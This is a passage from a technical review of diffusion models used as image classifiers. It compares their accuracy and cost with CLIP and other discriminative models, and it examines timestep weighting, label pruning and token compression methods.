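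Their largest gains deserve less trust. On spatial questions about other models' pictures, learned weights raised SD3-m's accuracy from 33% to 95%. But Jeong and colleagues fitted those weights to all of the data, including the test pictures, to find an upper bound. They also used a separate weight for every timestep instead of a cubic. Only 6 of Stable Diffusion 1.5's spatial pictures and 19 of Stable Diffusion 2.0's had passed their human check for correctness, so with 100 timesteps there could be four times as many weights as pictures.

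Some of SD3-m's errors also come from using too few noise samples. Jeong and colleagues normally used 30 timesteps per label. Using 100 raised SD3-m's accuracy on two-object images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 57% to 78%, without reweighting.

It is unclear why SD3-m is so sensitive. Jeong and colleagues suggest that its training data, which was smaller, more heavily filtered and chosen to match human preferences, may have weakened the model at some timesteps. They also link the problem to the domain gap, which they measured by generating images with SD3-m from each benchmark's captions and using CLIP embeddings to see how far these were from the real images. Learned weights tended to help more where the gap was larger, but this trend is based on seven benchmarks and did not appear in the older models.

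A classifier with these weights is a small discriminative classifier that takes the denoiser's errors as input. It isn't zero-shot, because it has learned from labelled examples of its task, and its score is no longer a likelihood, since the formula even allows negative weights. But four coefficients can't encode much about colours and objects, so the 98% on CLEVR binding suggests that SD3-m's errors already contained the information needed to answer correctly and that uniform averaging obscured it.

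### A time window for each label

A noise level that still separates cats from lorries may be too high to separate two breeds of terrier. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (Ramachandran, Lal and Sra, 2025) therefore gives each label its own range of timesteps. As noise increases, the noised images of any two classes become more alike until their statistics match, which is called a "merger". A label's range ends at its first merger with any other class.

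To find the mergers, they compute a covariance matrix for each class, which records how the values in its images vary together. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, measures the variation along the direction in which the images vary most. At timestep t it becomes

λ_t = ᾱ_t · λ₀ + (1 − ᾱ_t)

so the eigenvalues of all classes approach 1 as the noise grows. Two classes merge when their largest eigenvalues differ by less than a chosen threshold. The classifier turns the errors at each timestep into probabilities with a softmax and averages each label's probabilities over its own window.

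Ramachandran and colleagues also tried weights proportional to 1/SNR, leaving out the first 20 timesteps. These weights favour the noisiest timesteps that the window still allows. The table compares accuracy with Stable Diffusion:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method, rerun by Ramachandran and colleagues | 55.0% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Label windows, uniform weights | 57.9% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
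| Label windows, 1/SNR weights without the first 20 timesteps | 65.3% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Li and colleagues' own published figures | 61.4% | 88.5% | 87.3% |

The windows alone added between 0.5 and 3.3 points. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came with the 1/SNR weights, which need no labels. No run used those weights without windows, so it is hard to say how much the windows matter. The rerun baseline is also weaker than the results Li and colleagues published. The gain over those published results is about four points on ImageNet, two on Pets and zero on CIFAR-10. The choice of norm probably explains part of the difference between the two baselines, since Li and colleagues used absolute error on CIFAR-10 and the rerun used squared error.

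The merger test also ignores each class's average image. It compares only covariance matrices, which describe how a class varies around that average, so two classes can count as merged and still be easy to tell apart. Ramachandran and colleagues trained linear classifiers, without a diffusion model, to separate pairs of ImageNet classes at each noise level. At the merger time, the classifiers were still right 90% of the time on average, which was better than at other noise levels. Noise cannot add information about the class, so it presumably makes the remaining information easier for a linear classifier to use. The merger time may therefore be a good place to stop, even though the classes can still be told apart.

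Ramachandran and colleagues call their classifier zero-shot because it involves no training or fine-tuning of the model. But the windows depend on the covariance of each class, and computing that covariance requires labelled images of the class. A classifier with these windows therefore isn't zero-shot by the usual definition.

### Choosing the noise itself

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, fix the timestep at 500 and choose the noise field instead, because different random fields often lead to different predictions for the same image. Noise destroys part of the image, and the correct label can only help the denoiser restore the parts that were destroyed. If the noise mostly damages the background, the errors provide little information about the object.

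Wang and Chen learn a single noise field for the whole dataset, plus a small network that adjusts the field to suit each image. They train both on 1 to 16 labelled images per class and leave the diffusion model unchanged. The errors for different labels are nearly equal, so training on them directly hardly changes the noise. Wang and Chen therefore rescale each image's errors to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

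On ImageNet, one random noise field gave 17.3% accuracy, and averaging over five gave 25.9%. The learned noise reached 29.1% with one denoiser pass per label, but it was trained on 16 images per class, so the method is few-shot rather than zero-shot. The baseline it beats is also weak, because Li and colleagues found that averaging several draws at one timestep scales poorly. Their classifier, which used many more passes spread over all timesteps, reached 61.4%.

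The learned noise changes as Wang and Chen's explanation predicts. The share of fine-grained variation in the noise fell when they trained it on CIFAR-10, where overall shape distinguishes most classes, and rose when they trained it on a dataset of textures. However, some of the improvement may come from the small network doing part of the classification itself, since it sees the image and learns from class labels.

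Wang and Chen also tested noise trained on four images per ImageNet class, unchanged, on eight other datasets. Its accuracy averaged 37.7%, against 34.8% for five random fields. It did better on six datasets, by as much as 12 points on Flowers102, and worse on CIFAR-10 (by 6.7 points) and STL-10 (by 3.8). These transfer results do count as zero-shot, in the same sense as Clark and Jaini's exponential on Caltech101, because the labels came from a different task.

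## How accurate are diffusion classifiers compared with discriminative models?

Since 2023, the best diffusion classifiers have matched moderately strong discriminative models and trailed the strong ones. On zero-shot ImageNet, they are now about 20 points behind the best openly available model. When both kinds of classifier are trained on the same labelled photos, the gap is only two to four points.

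### Stable Diffusion against CLIP

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 on eight datasets and compared it with CLIP ResNet-50, one of the smaller CLIP models, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much larger model built on a vision transformer. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on five of the datasets. Food-101 contains photos of 101 dishes, and FGVC-Aircraft covers 100 kinds of aircraft, many of which look alike.

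| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Food-101 | 77.7% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 26.4% | 19.3% | 42.3% |

Stable Diffusion beat CLIP ResNet-50 on every dataset except Food-101. OpenCLIP beat Stable Diffusion on all eight, by 3 points on STL-10 and up to 26 on ObjectNet. Li and colleagues call their classifier "competitive with OpenCLIP ViT-H", which seems generous, since their classifier makes about 1.7 times as many mistakes on ImageNet.

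CLIP ResNet-50 is also a weak baseline. Larger CLIP models beat Stable Diffusion's 61.4% on ImageNet. *SigLIP 2* (2025) lists 68.3% for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and 75.5% with a ViT-L/14.

Li and colleagues used only 2,000 ImageNet images, about two per class, because each image takes so much computation. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 61.4% on 2,000 images, that is 1.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. Sampling error can't explain a 15-point gap to OpenCLIP, but the 3-point lead over CLIP ResNet-50 is less secure. If CLIP's score came from a different sample of 2,000 images, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, nearly as large as the lead. It would be smaller if both models classified the same images, because a sample with unusually many hard photos would lower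 both scores.

The lead also depends on the version of Stable Diffusion. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper reported 58.4% on ImageNet because it used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The later version, which the table follows, uses 2.0. With 2.1, the lead over CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet shrinks to 0.2 points, and CLIP is also more accurate on Flowers102 and ObjectNet. Li and colleagues don't know why 2.1 classifies worse. They suggest that extra training on large images made it lose what it had learned from smaller ones, or that a looser content filter let many pictures of people into the training data, which don't help with recognising objects.

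Overall, in Li and colleagues' zero-shot tests, Stable Diffusion was roughly level with the weakest CLIP model on most tasks, clearly better than it on CIFAR-10 and Aircraft, and well behind OpenCLIP on nearly every task. On Flowers102, Stable Diffusion 2.0 beat CLIP ResNet-50's 65.9% only because they chose absolute error for that dataset.

### Imagen and the size of the image

Clark and Jaini used a stronger version of CLIP. They also controlled for image size because they classified with Imagen's 64×64 model. Imagen's first super-resolution model, which enlarges the 64×64 images, scored just 16.1% on ImageNet.

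They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on the larger photos in two ways. In one test, they shrank each photo to 64×64 and then enlarged it to CLIP's input size of 224×224, so that CLIP had no more detail than Imagen. In the other, they resized the photo directly to 224×224. Stable Diffusion 1.4 received the photos at 512×512.

| Dataset | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP, 64×64 detail | CLIP, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
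| ImageNet | 62.7% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 75.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.0% | 77.8% | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 66.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| Food-101 | 68.4% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 93.3% |

Imagen and CLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet when their images have equal detail. The 0.7-point difference between them is within the sampling error of about 1.5 points either way, as Clark and Jaini used 4,096 test images per dataset. With full-size photos, CLIP leads by 12 points. The equal-detail test is better for judging how much a diffusion model has learned about images, but the full-size test is more useful for choosing a classifier. Image size doesn't explain Stable Diffusion's lower accuracy, since it gets more pixels than CLIP and still trails it by 13 points on ImageNet and 22 on Food-101.

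Stanford Cars, a dataset of car makes and models, is the exception. Both diffusion models beat CLIP there even when CLIP uses the full-size photos.

Imagen did best on eight datasets that Clark and Jaini treat as low-resolution, beating CLIP on seven and tying on STL-10. It scored 84.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with CLIP's 68.6%, and 62.7% on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photos of house numbers, compared with CLIP's 21.5%. Clark and Jaini link the SVHN result to Imagen's ability to draw legible text. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which draws text badly, scored 13.4% on SVHN, where guessing gets about 10%. The low resolution of the images also hurts Stable Diffusion.

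Clark and Jaini used CIFAR-100 to design their timestep weights, but this is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 16 points on that dataset, since such tuning usually adds only about one point.

The models in this comparison differ in more than their training objective. The 64×64 Imagen model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 860 million image-caption pairs. CLIP ViT-L/14 has about 400 million parameters and was trained on 400 million pairs, but it processed 12.8 billion images in total, counting repeats, against about 5 billion for Imagen. OpenAI built CLIP to transfer to tasks like these, whereas Google built Imagen to generate images. Clark and Jaini say that the fair test would be to train models of the same size on the same data, which would have been very expensive.

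They also used a single prompt per class for every model. This probably didn't put CLIP at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where Clark and Jaini's 75.1% for CLIP is close to the 75.5% listed in *SigLIP 2*. Averaging many prompts raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points in Radford and colleagues' tests, but a well-chosen single prompt seems to recover most of that benefit. Clark and Jaini chose "A bad photo of a" followed by the label because it suits all three models. The diffusion models were not very sensitive to wording, and four prompts on CIFAR-100 gave accuracies within 1.5 points of each other.

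### The same model can score very differently

Both teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and five of their datasets overlap. The results should be similar, but several are far apart:

| Dataset | Li and colleagues' protocol | Clark and Jaini's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| STL-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Food-101 | 77.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 72.1% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 87.4% | 72.5% |

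Sampling error could explain much of the difference between the ImageNet and STL-10 figures, but the gaps of 14 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and Pets are too large for that. The two protocols differ in their timestep weights, rules for dropping unlikely labels and measures of error. On CIFAR-10, the error measure may account for most of the gap, since switching from squared to absolute error raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 87.1%, and Clark and Jaini always used squared error. On Pets, the same switch made only half a point of difference, so the gap there must have some other cause, which is unclear.

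This makes small differences between diffusion classifiers and CLIP hard to interpret. On Pets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is two points ahead of CLIP ResNet-50 under Li and colleagues' protocol but would be 13 points behind under Clark and Jaini's. A discriminative model such as CLIP has fewer settings to get wrong. It always gives the same score for a given image and prompt, while a diffusion classifier's result also depends on the random noise.

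### Synthetic images and internal features

Li and colleagues compared direct scoring with the two other routes from a diffusion model to a classifier, using Stable Diffusion 2.0 for all three:

| Method | Real labelled photos used | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers102 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated images | None | 18.9% | 31.3% | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| Training on internal features | Full training set | 56.6% | 75.9% | 70.0% | 35.2% |
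| Direct scoring | None | 61.4% | 87.3% | 66.3% | 26.4% |

The researchers generated 10,000 pictures per class for the first method, and they attribute its low scores to quirks of generated pictures. The problem could not have shown up during training because they decided when to stop by checking accuracy on held-out generated pictures.

More surprisingly, direct scoring beat the internal features on ImageNet, even though the classifier built on those features was trained with all the labels. The features did better on Flowers102 and Aircraft, possibly because web captions rarely name the exact aeroplane variant or flower species, while the training labels do.

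Neither baseline shows the best its method can do. The features came from one layer of the denoiser at one noise level, with an empty prompt, and other choices might work better. Generated images can also give much higher accuracy than 18.9%. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached 71.4% on ImageNet by comparing photos with generated images using features from DINOv2, a separate image encoder. That is well above any zero-shot result from denoising error, but much of the accuracy must come from DINOv2.

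### Training on the same photos

The cleanest comparison uses DiT, the diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues compared it with ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) trained on the same images, and tested every model on the same 10,000 validation images. Classifying each image with DiT took 250 denoiser passes per class.

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) ran a similar test on ImageNet-100, which has 100 randomly selected classes with 50 test images each. The table shows both sets of results.

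| Model | 1,000 classes (2023) | 100 classes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 92.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 94.2% |
| DiT at 256×256 | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| DiT at 512×512 | 79.1% | not tested |

In the 2023 test, DiT scored 1.4 points higher than ResNet-101 and 2.1 points lower than ViT-B/16. Both differences are probably real, because with 10,000 images the sampling error of each score is only about 0.8 points. But DiT needed 512×512 images to score higher than ResNet-101, and ResNets of this kind normally take 224×224. At 256×256, DiT was level with ResNet-101.

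The comparison may also understate DiT's potential accuracy. The only data augmentation used to train DiT was horizontal flipping. Discriminative models usually train with much heavier augmentation, such as random cropping and blending photos together, to prevent overfitting. Li and colleagues expect similar augmentation to improve DiT, which is plausible, but they did not retrain it to test this.

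DiT did somewhat worse in the 2025 test, scoring 1.6 points below ResNet-50 after scoring 0.8 above it in 2023. To save computation, Chen and colleagues ran 25 passes for each class and then more for only the best five, so they will sometimes have dropped the right answer. The number of passes matters, because 25 per class with no second stage gave only 86.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that discriminative models still perform better overall on ImageNet and most of its variants. The hard photos in ImageNet-A are a partial exception, since DiT beats the ResNets there.

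Chen and colleagues also tried two other kinds of generative model. One used MeanFlow, a method that lets a flow-matching model generate a picture in a single step. This model scored 50.3% with 25 passes per class, 36 points below DiT with the same number of passes. Its errors in predicted velocity were larger than DiT's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the MeanFlow training target adds noise to the error, which hides the effect of the label. A model that generates pictures efficiently may therefore be poor at classifying them, at least with this kind of score.

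The other was a visual autoregressive model, or VAR. It represents a picture as a series of grids of discrete codes, from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the ones before. It can therefore compute the exact probability of the codes in a single pass, without a lower bound or random noise. On its own, the VAR classifier scored 83.3%. Fine-tuning and averaging over slightly altered copies of the image raised this to 89.3%, about a point below DiT. The fine-tuning trained the model to lower the probability of a picture under wrong labels, which is a form of discriminative training, so an exact likelihood was evidently not enough to make this classifier accurate.

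On equal data, DiT trails the best ViT in these tests by two to four points. Zimmermann and colleagues' earlier classifier trailed its discriminative counterpart by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The zero-shot gap between Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP is about 15 points, so modelling whole images probably isn't its main cause. Differences in training data and in how the models learn to connect words with images are likelier causes. This inference is uncertain because learning 1,000 fixed labels, each with over a thousand photos, is much easier than learning what words mean from web captions.

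### Has the gap narrowed?

Classifiers that score labels by denoising error have improved a little since 2023. The best recent ImageNet accuracy is 65.3%, which Ramachandran and colleagues reached in 2025 using label windows. They report 76.9% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, so the gap to that one model has shrunk from about 15 points to 12. But their windows need labelled images. Without labelled images, none of the denoising-error classifiers described above has beaten the 62.7% that Imagen reached in 2023.

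Discriminative models have improved faster. In February 2025, *SigLIP 2* reported 85.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The model learns to judge separately whether each image and caption match, whereas CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a large batch. Two months later, *Perception Encoder* reported 85.4% for a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion image-caption pairs and then on 22 million videos. It also lists 86.3% for CoCa, an older model that relied on a private Google dataset.

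For each dataset, the next table compares *Perception Encoder* with the highest diffusion classifier score from Li and colleagues, Clark and Jaini, or Ramachandran and colleagues. It leaves out runs in which CLIP helped to narrow down the labels. Taking the best of several models and settings favours the diffusion classifiers.

| Dataset | Best diffusion classifier | *Perception Encoder* |
|---|---|---|
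| ImageNet | 65.3% | 85.4% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.0% | 94.7% |
| Food-101 | 78.4% | 96.9% |
| Flowers102 | 66.3% | 91.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1% | 78.2% |

On ImageNet, the gap between diffusion classifiers and discriminative models is now 20 points, up from 15 points between Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP in 2023. Measured against CoCa at both dates, it has narrowed only slightly, from about 24 points to 21. The difference is greatest on Aircraft, where discriminative models have almost doubled their accuracy since OpenCLIP scored 42.3% in Li and colleagues' test, while diffusion classifiers have stayed below 30%.

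The latest discriminative models also train on generative tasks. SigLIP 2, for example, learned to write captions and describe particular regions of an image. But it generates text from images without having to model how images look, so this training doesn't support the case for diffusion classifiers.

Better image generators have not reliably made better classifiers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did worse than 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3 needed its timestep weights adjusted, and FLUX.1-dev barely beat guessing with the standard protocol. In 2023, Li and colleagues predicted that Imagen would classify better than Stable Diffusion because its text encoder, T5, was trained on far more text than CLIP's. Clark and Jaini's results don't settle this, because Imagen beat Stable Diffusion 1.4 by less than a percentage point on ImageNet but used images with one sixty-fourth as many pixels.

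Researchers seem to have largely stopped competing on accuracy. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026) still cites the 2023 win over CLIP ResNet-50 as the result that established the method. The paper is about bias, which it says earlier work on diffusion classifiers had mostly ignored.

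## What does one prediction cost, and how far can the cost be cut?

A diffusion classifier runs its denoiser once for every combination of label and noise sample. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 1,000 samples per label, classifying one photo would take a million denoiser passes. CLIP runs its image encoder once per photo and compares the resulting embedding, a list of numbers, with the embeddings of the 1,000 labels. These comparisons are quick, and the text encoder processes each label only once because the label embeddings can be stored and reused for later photos.

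A diffusion classifier can also keep its text embeddings in memory, but this saves very little compute. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt feeds into many of the denoiser's layers, so a different label changes the calculation almost from the start and the denoiser has to run again. The compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of labels.

### From passes to seconds

In 2023, Li and colleagues estimated that classifying one ImageNet photo with Stable Diffusion at 512×512 pixels took about 1,000 seconds on an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Datasets with fewer labels took less time per image: 51 seconds for Food-101, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for Pets.

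These times already include a lot of optimisation. Li and colleagues ran the network at half precision in batches of 32, with a fast implementation of attention. They also pruned unlikely labels early, which cut the number of passes per photo from a million to 100,000. Those passes took 1,000 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds each. Without pruning, one photo would have taken nearly three hours.

Qi and colleagues report a similar time of 1,133 seconds per photo on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. At that speed, one GPU would take about 1.8 years to classify the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set. This is why ImageNet results for diffusion classifiers usually come from a few thousand photos.

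*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a survey from August 2026, notes that classification can still require a lot of computation because every candidate label needs several evaluations. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, which studied bias rather than efficiency, used 50 passes per label with no pruning. That is feasible for the 37 labels of Pets (1,850 passes per image) but not for a large ImageNet experiment.

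### Dropping unlikely labels in stages

Most labels are obviously wrong for a given photo and can be ruled out with a few noisy measurements, so Li and colleagues score the labels in rounds. On Pets, they first test all 37 labels with the same 25 noise samples, which takes 925 passes. They then keep the five labels with the lowest average error and test each with another 225 samples, which takes 1,125 passes. The total is 2,050 passes, compared with 9,250 if every label had received all 250 samples.

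The first round only has to keep the right label among the best five, which is much easier than picking it outright. The final choice is as precise as before, because the five remaining labels each end up with the full 250 samples.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues use four rounds:

| Round | Labels still in the running | New samples per label | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
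| 2 | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

Three quarters of the passes go to the first two rounds, which only eliminate bad labels, so the obvious way to save more is to shorten those rounds. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2026 work on BiGain. They gave each of the 1,000 labels five samples, then brought the best 50 labels up to 20 samples each and the best 10 up to 100 each. The total is 6,550 passes, about a fifteenth of Li and colleagues' total. On Pets, their schedule takes 260 passes.

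The shorter schedules seem to lower accuracy by several points. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, Liu and colleagues report 57.1% on ImageNet and 81.0% on Pets, whereas Li and colleagues reached 61.4% and 87.3%. Other differences between the two teams' setups may explain some of the gap. But five samples are very few when the difference between two labels is small compared with its random variation, so the first round probably eliminates some correct labels.

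### Letting a statistical test decide

A fixed schedule uses as much computation on an easy photo as on a hard one. Clark and Jaini vary the amount. After each new noise sample, their classifier finds the label with the lowest average error so far and compares every other remaining label with it, using a paired t-test. The test divides the average difference between the two labels' errors by the standard error of that difference, which shrinks as samples accumulate. If two equally good labels would very rarely differ this much (a p-value below 0.002), the classifier drops the worse one. It stops when one label remains or after 2,000 samples.

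In the earlier fox example, after four samples "house cat" is worse than "red fox" by 9 units on average, with a standard error of 1.6, and "coyote" is worse by 2 units, with a standard error of 1.1. Neither difference passes such a strict test on four samples. But if the same pattern continued, both rivals would be eliminated at the 20th sample, and the classifier would answer "red fox" after 60 passes.

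Statisticians call this kind of problem best-arm identification. A gambler doesn't know the payouts of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here each label is a machine and each denoiser pass is a pull. The gambler only needs enough evidence to rule out the bad machines, not an accurate estimate of each one's payout.

Clark and Jaini acknowledge that the errors don't quite meet the assumptions of a t-test. Repeating the test after every sample also makes it more likely that the correct label is dropped by chance. They guard against this with the strict threshold and by scoring every label at least 20 times before dropping any. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, that minimum takes 20,000 passes, more than Liu and colleagues' entire schedule.

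With Imagen on CIFAR-100, pruning cut the number of samples by a factor of 8 to 10, on top of the roughly hundredfold saving from shared noise. The classifier still needed tens of passes per label on average, and Clark and Jaini say it takes too much computation to be very practical.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, combined the same two ideas, shared noise and a search that narrows down the labels. They report that this cut the computation tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet, without weakening the mathematical guarantee they were studying, that small changes to an image cannot change its label. The saving is presumably larger on ImageNet because its longer list of labels contains more that are easy to rule out.

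These pruning methods still choose the label with the lowest denoising error among those that remain, so they should keep any advantage of scoring by denoising error. The only new kind of mistake is dropping the correct label too early.

### Searching a tree of labels

Pruning in rounds still scores every label at least a few times. *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by arranging the labels in a tree. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so a hammerhead shark is already listed as a kind of animal. The classifier scores a few broad categories with prompts such as "a photo of a [category]", discards the worst-scoring categories and everything beneath them, and repeats this one level down. When it reaches individual labels, it runs the ordinary method on those that remain.

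This only works if a broad prompt lowers the denoising error for the photos it describes. "Living thing" and "non-living thing" were too vague, as both gave the same error. Shanbhag and colleagues therefore start one level lower, with groups such as animals and vehicles.

They tried two rules for discarding categories, using Stable Diffusion 2.0 on ImageNet:

| Search | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Reported time |
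|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 64.7% | 89.7% | 1,600 s |
| Keep a fixed half at each level | 64.9% | 86.3% | 980 s |
| Keep categories within two standard deviations of the best | 63.2% | 86.3% | 650 s |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of photos whose right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. It fell by 3.4 points under both rules, which suggests that the tree search discards some right labels. Top-1 accuracy barely changed, probably because most of these labels would have ranked second to fifth anyway.

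The time savings are less certain than the accuracies. Another of their tables gives 980 seconds for the two-standard-deviation rule as well, so that rule saves either 39% or 59% of the time. One caption also describes the times as "per class". The accuracies don't show that the tree makes the classifier better. Both tree searches beat the 62.7% that Imagen reached in 2023, but so does the full search, at 64.7%, which is three points above Li and colleagues' result with the same model.

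CIFAR-100 has no ready-made tree of this kind, so Shanbhag and colleagues built one. Accuracy with the tree ranged from 56.8% to 72.2%, depending on how aggressively they pruned it, compared with 68.9% for the full search. The best setting was also about a third faster than the full search. But because accuracy varies so much between settings, users would need labelled images to choose one, and the classifier would then no longer be strictly zero-shot.

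### Filtering the labels with CLIP

A small discriminative model can rule out most labels almost for free. Li and colleagues used CLIP ResNet-50 to pick the 20 likeliest labels for each photo and ran the diffusion classifier only on those. On ImageNet, this cut the estimated time from 1,000 seconds to 150. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, it also raised the accuracy on most of the datasets where it removed any labels:

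| Dataset | Diffusion classifier alone | With CLIP filter | CLIP ResNet-50 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.4% | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| Flowers102 | 56.8% | 59.8% | 65.9% |
| Food-101 | 77.9% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 24.3% | 24.6% | 19.3% |

The combination can beat either model alone because the two make different mistakes. CLIP removes some labels that the diffusion classifier would have wrongly preferred, and the diffusion classifier then distinguishes between some of the labels that CLIP confuses. On Aircraft, CLIP alone is right only 19% of the time, but its shortlist of 20 labels still helps.

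On Flowers102 and Food-101, however, adding the diffusion model to CLIP lowered accuracy and took longer. On ImageNet, it took 150 seconds per photo and raised the accuracy of CLIP ResNet-50 by 2.3 points. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 beats CLIP ResNet-50 by more than 18 points with one run of a larger encoder.

The filter also makes the classifier depend on CLIP. Denoising error still decides between the last 20 labels, but if a misleading texture causes CLIP to remove the right label, the diffusion model can't bring it back. The combination therefore probably keeps only part of any robustness that the diffusion classifier has.

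### Smaller images

The other way to save time is to make each pass faster, most simply by shrinking the image. Stable Diffusion's latent has 64×64 positions for a 512×512-pixel image, but only 16×16, a sixteenth as many, for a 128×128-pixel image. Li and colleagues estimated that this reduction would cut the time to classify an ImageNet photo, with the CLIP filter, from 150 seconds to about 9.

Li and colleagues did not measure accuracy at that size, and it could be much worse. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on larger images, so a 16×16 latent is unlike anything in its training data. They suggest that the model would need retraining before anyone could judge the effect.

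Models trained on small images show more clearly how resolution affects accuracy. For DiT, Li and colleagues found that a pass at 256×256 pixels takes about a quarter of the compute of one at 512×512, while accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.6 points lower. Imagen's 64×64 model matched Stable Diffusion on ImageNet with far fewer pixels. Smaller images therefore seem to save compute with little loss of accuracy when the model was designed for them, and the score is still the same denoising error.

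### Compressing tokens inside the denoiser

Liu and colleagues keep the image size the same and reduce the computation inside the network. Compression saves the most in the self-attention layers, where each token, or position in the latent grid, draws information from every other token. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 tokens and almost 17 million pairs.

Their first method, token merging, averages similar tokens before the attention layer and copies the result back afterwards. Image generators already do this, but merging at random places blurs the edges and textures that a classifier needs. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each token with its four neighbours and merge only where the difference is small, as in a clear sky but not along the outline of a cat.

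Their other method, downsampling, reduces the number of keys and values in attention. An attention layer compares each token's query with a key from every token, then gives that token the values that belong to the best matches. Liu and colleagues keep all 4,096 queries but halve the grid of keys and values in each direction, to 1,024, which leaves a quarter of the query-key pairs. Because every position still has its own query, the network loses less spatial detail than if the queries were downsampled too.

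The table shows results with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The speed-up is for one denoiser step on an RTX 4090. ToMe is an earlier merging method that ignores edges.

| Method | Speed-up | ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.00× | 57.1% | 73.1% | 81.0% |
| Downsampling by half | 1.57× | 56.3% | 72.9% | 81.5% |
| Edge-aware merging of 70% | 1.65× | 44.5% | 61.3% | 74.6% |
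| ToMe merging of 70% | 1.63× | 37.4% | 56.4% | 65.8% |

Downsampling is the better choice for Stable Diffusion. It gives nearly the same speed-up as heavy merging and loses less than a point of accuracy on ImageNet, which is within the sampling error of about two points. The paper's headline gain of 7.15 points is for merging compared with ToMe, and the same setting loses more than 12 points compared with the uncompressed model.

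The speed-up may be smaller in a well-optimised classifier. Downsampling removed only 11% of the network's arithmetic operations but 36% of its running time, so something other than arithmetic must have slowed the attention layers, probably memory traffic. Fast attention routines like those Li and colleagues used address the same problem, so the two speed-ups might overlap. DiT also loses more accuracy from compression than Stable Diffusion does. Downsampling by half lowered DiT's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 84.8% to 78.4%.

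Compression does not change the scoring rule, and the comparison between labels stays fair because every label gets the same noise and the same compressed denoiser. However, the denoising errors now come from a slightly damaged model. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy and image quality but not robustness, so it is an open question whether a compressed classifier resists misleading textures as well as a full one.

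### Savings that don't carry over from image generation

Much of the research on speeding up diffusion models does not help classifiers. Many methods reduce the number of steps needed to turn noise into a picture, but a classifier never takes those steps. Other methods reuse some of the network's computations from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues note that such caching is incompatible with diffusion classification, because the noise samples are drawn independently rather than being successive stages of one picture.

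Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of samples needed by using less extreme noise. On a tenth of the Pets images, accuracy was 87.5% with ordinary random noise, 81.5% when values beyond 2.5 standard deviations were cut off, 49.9% when the cutoff was one standard deviation, and 41.3% with no noise at all. The denoiser learned to remove ordinary Gaussian noise, so its errors on anything else don't reliably indicate the label.

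Wang and Chen's learned noise field needs one pass per label. An ImageNet photo therefore takes 1,000 passes, a hundredth of Li and colleagues' total, but accuracy was only 29.1%. With 16 labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, one round of training took only about 11 seconds, compared with about 220 seconds for inference. Wang and Chen say the remaining limitation is that the denoiser still has to process the image separately for every label.

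### One pass for all labels

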